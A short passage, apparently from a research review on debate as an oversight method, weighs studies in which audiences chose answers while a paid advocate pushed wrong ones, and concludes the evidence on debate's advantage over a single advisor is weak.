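On the whole, this evidence is less favourable to debate than the positive average effect of refutational messages. Of the two research programmes with all three features, one found no gain from the arguments. The other found that giving reasons helped on easy problems, but on hard ones it helped no more than giving answers alone. Both programmes deserve more weight than the average for refutational messages, because their audiences had to find a right answer while someone was paid to lead them to a wrong one.

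This is still weak evidence against debate's advantage over a single advisor, because neither programme measured how much an unreliable advisor would have helped or hurt on its own. Michael and colleagues did measure this with human speakers and found that debate did better.
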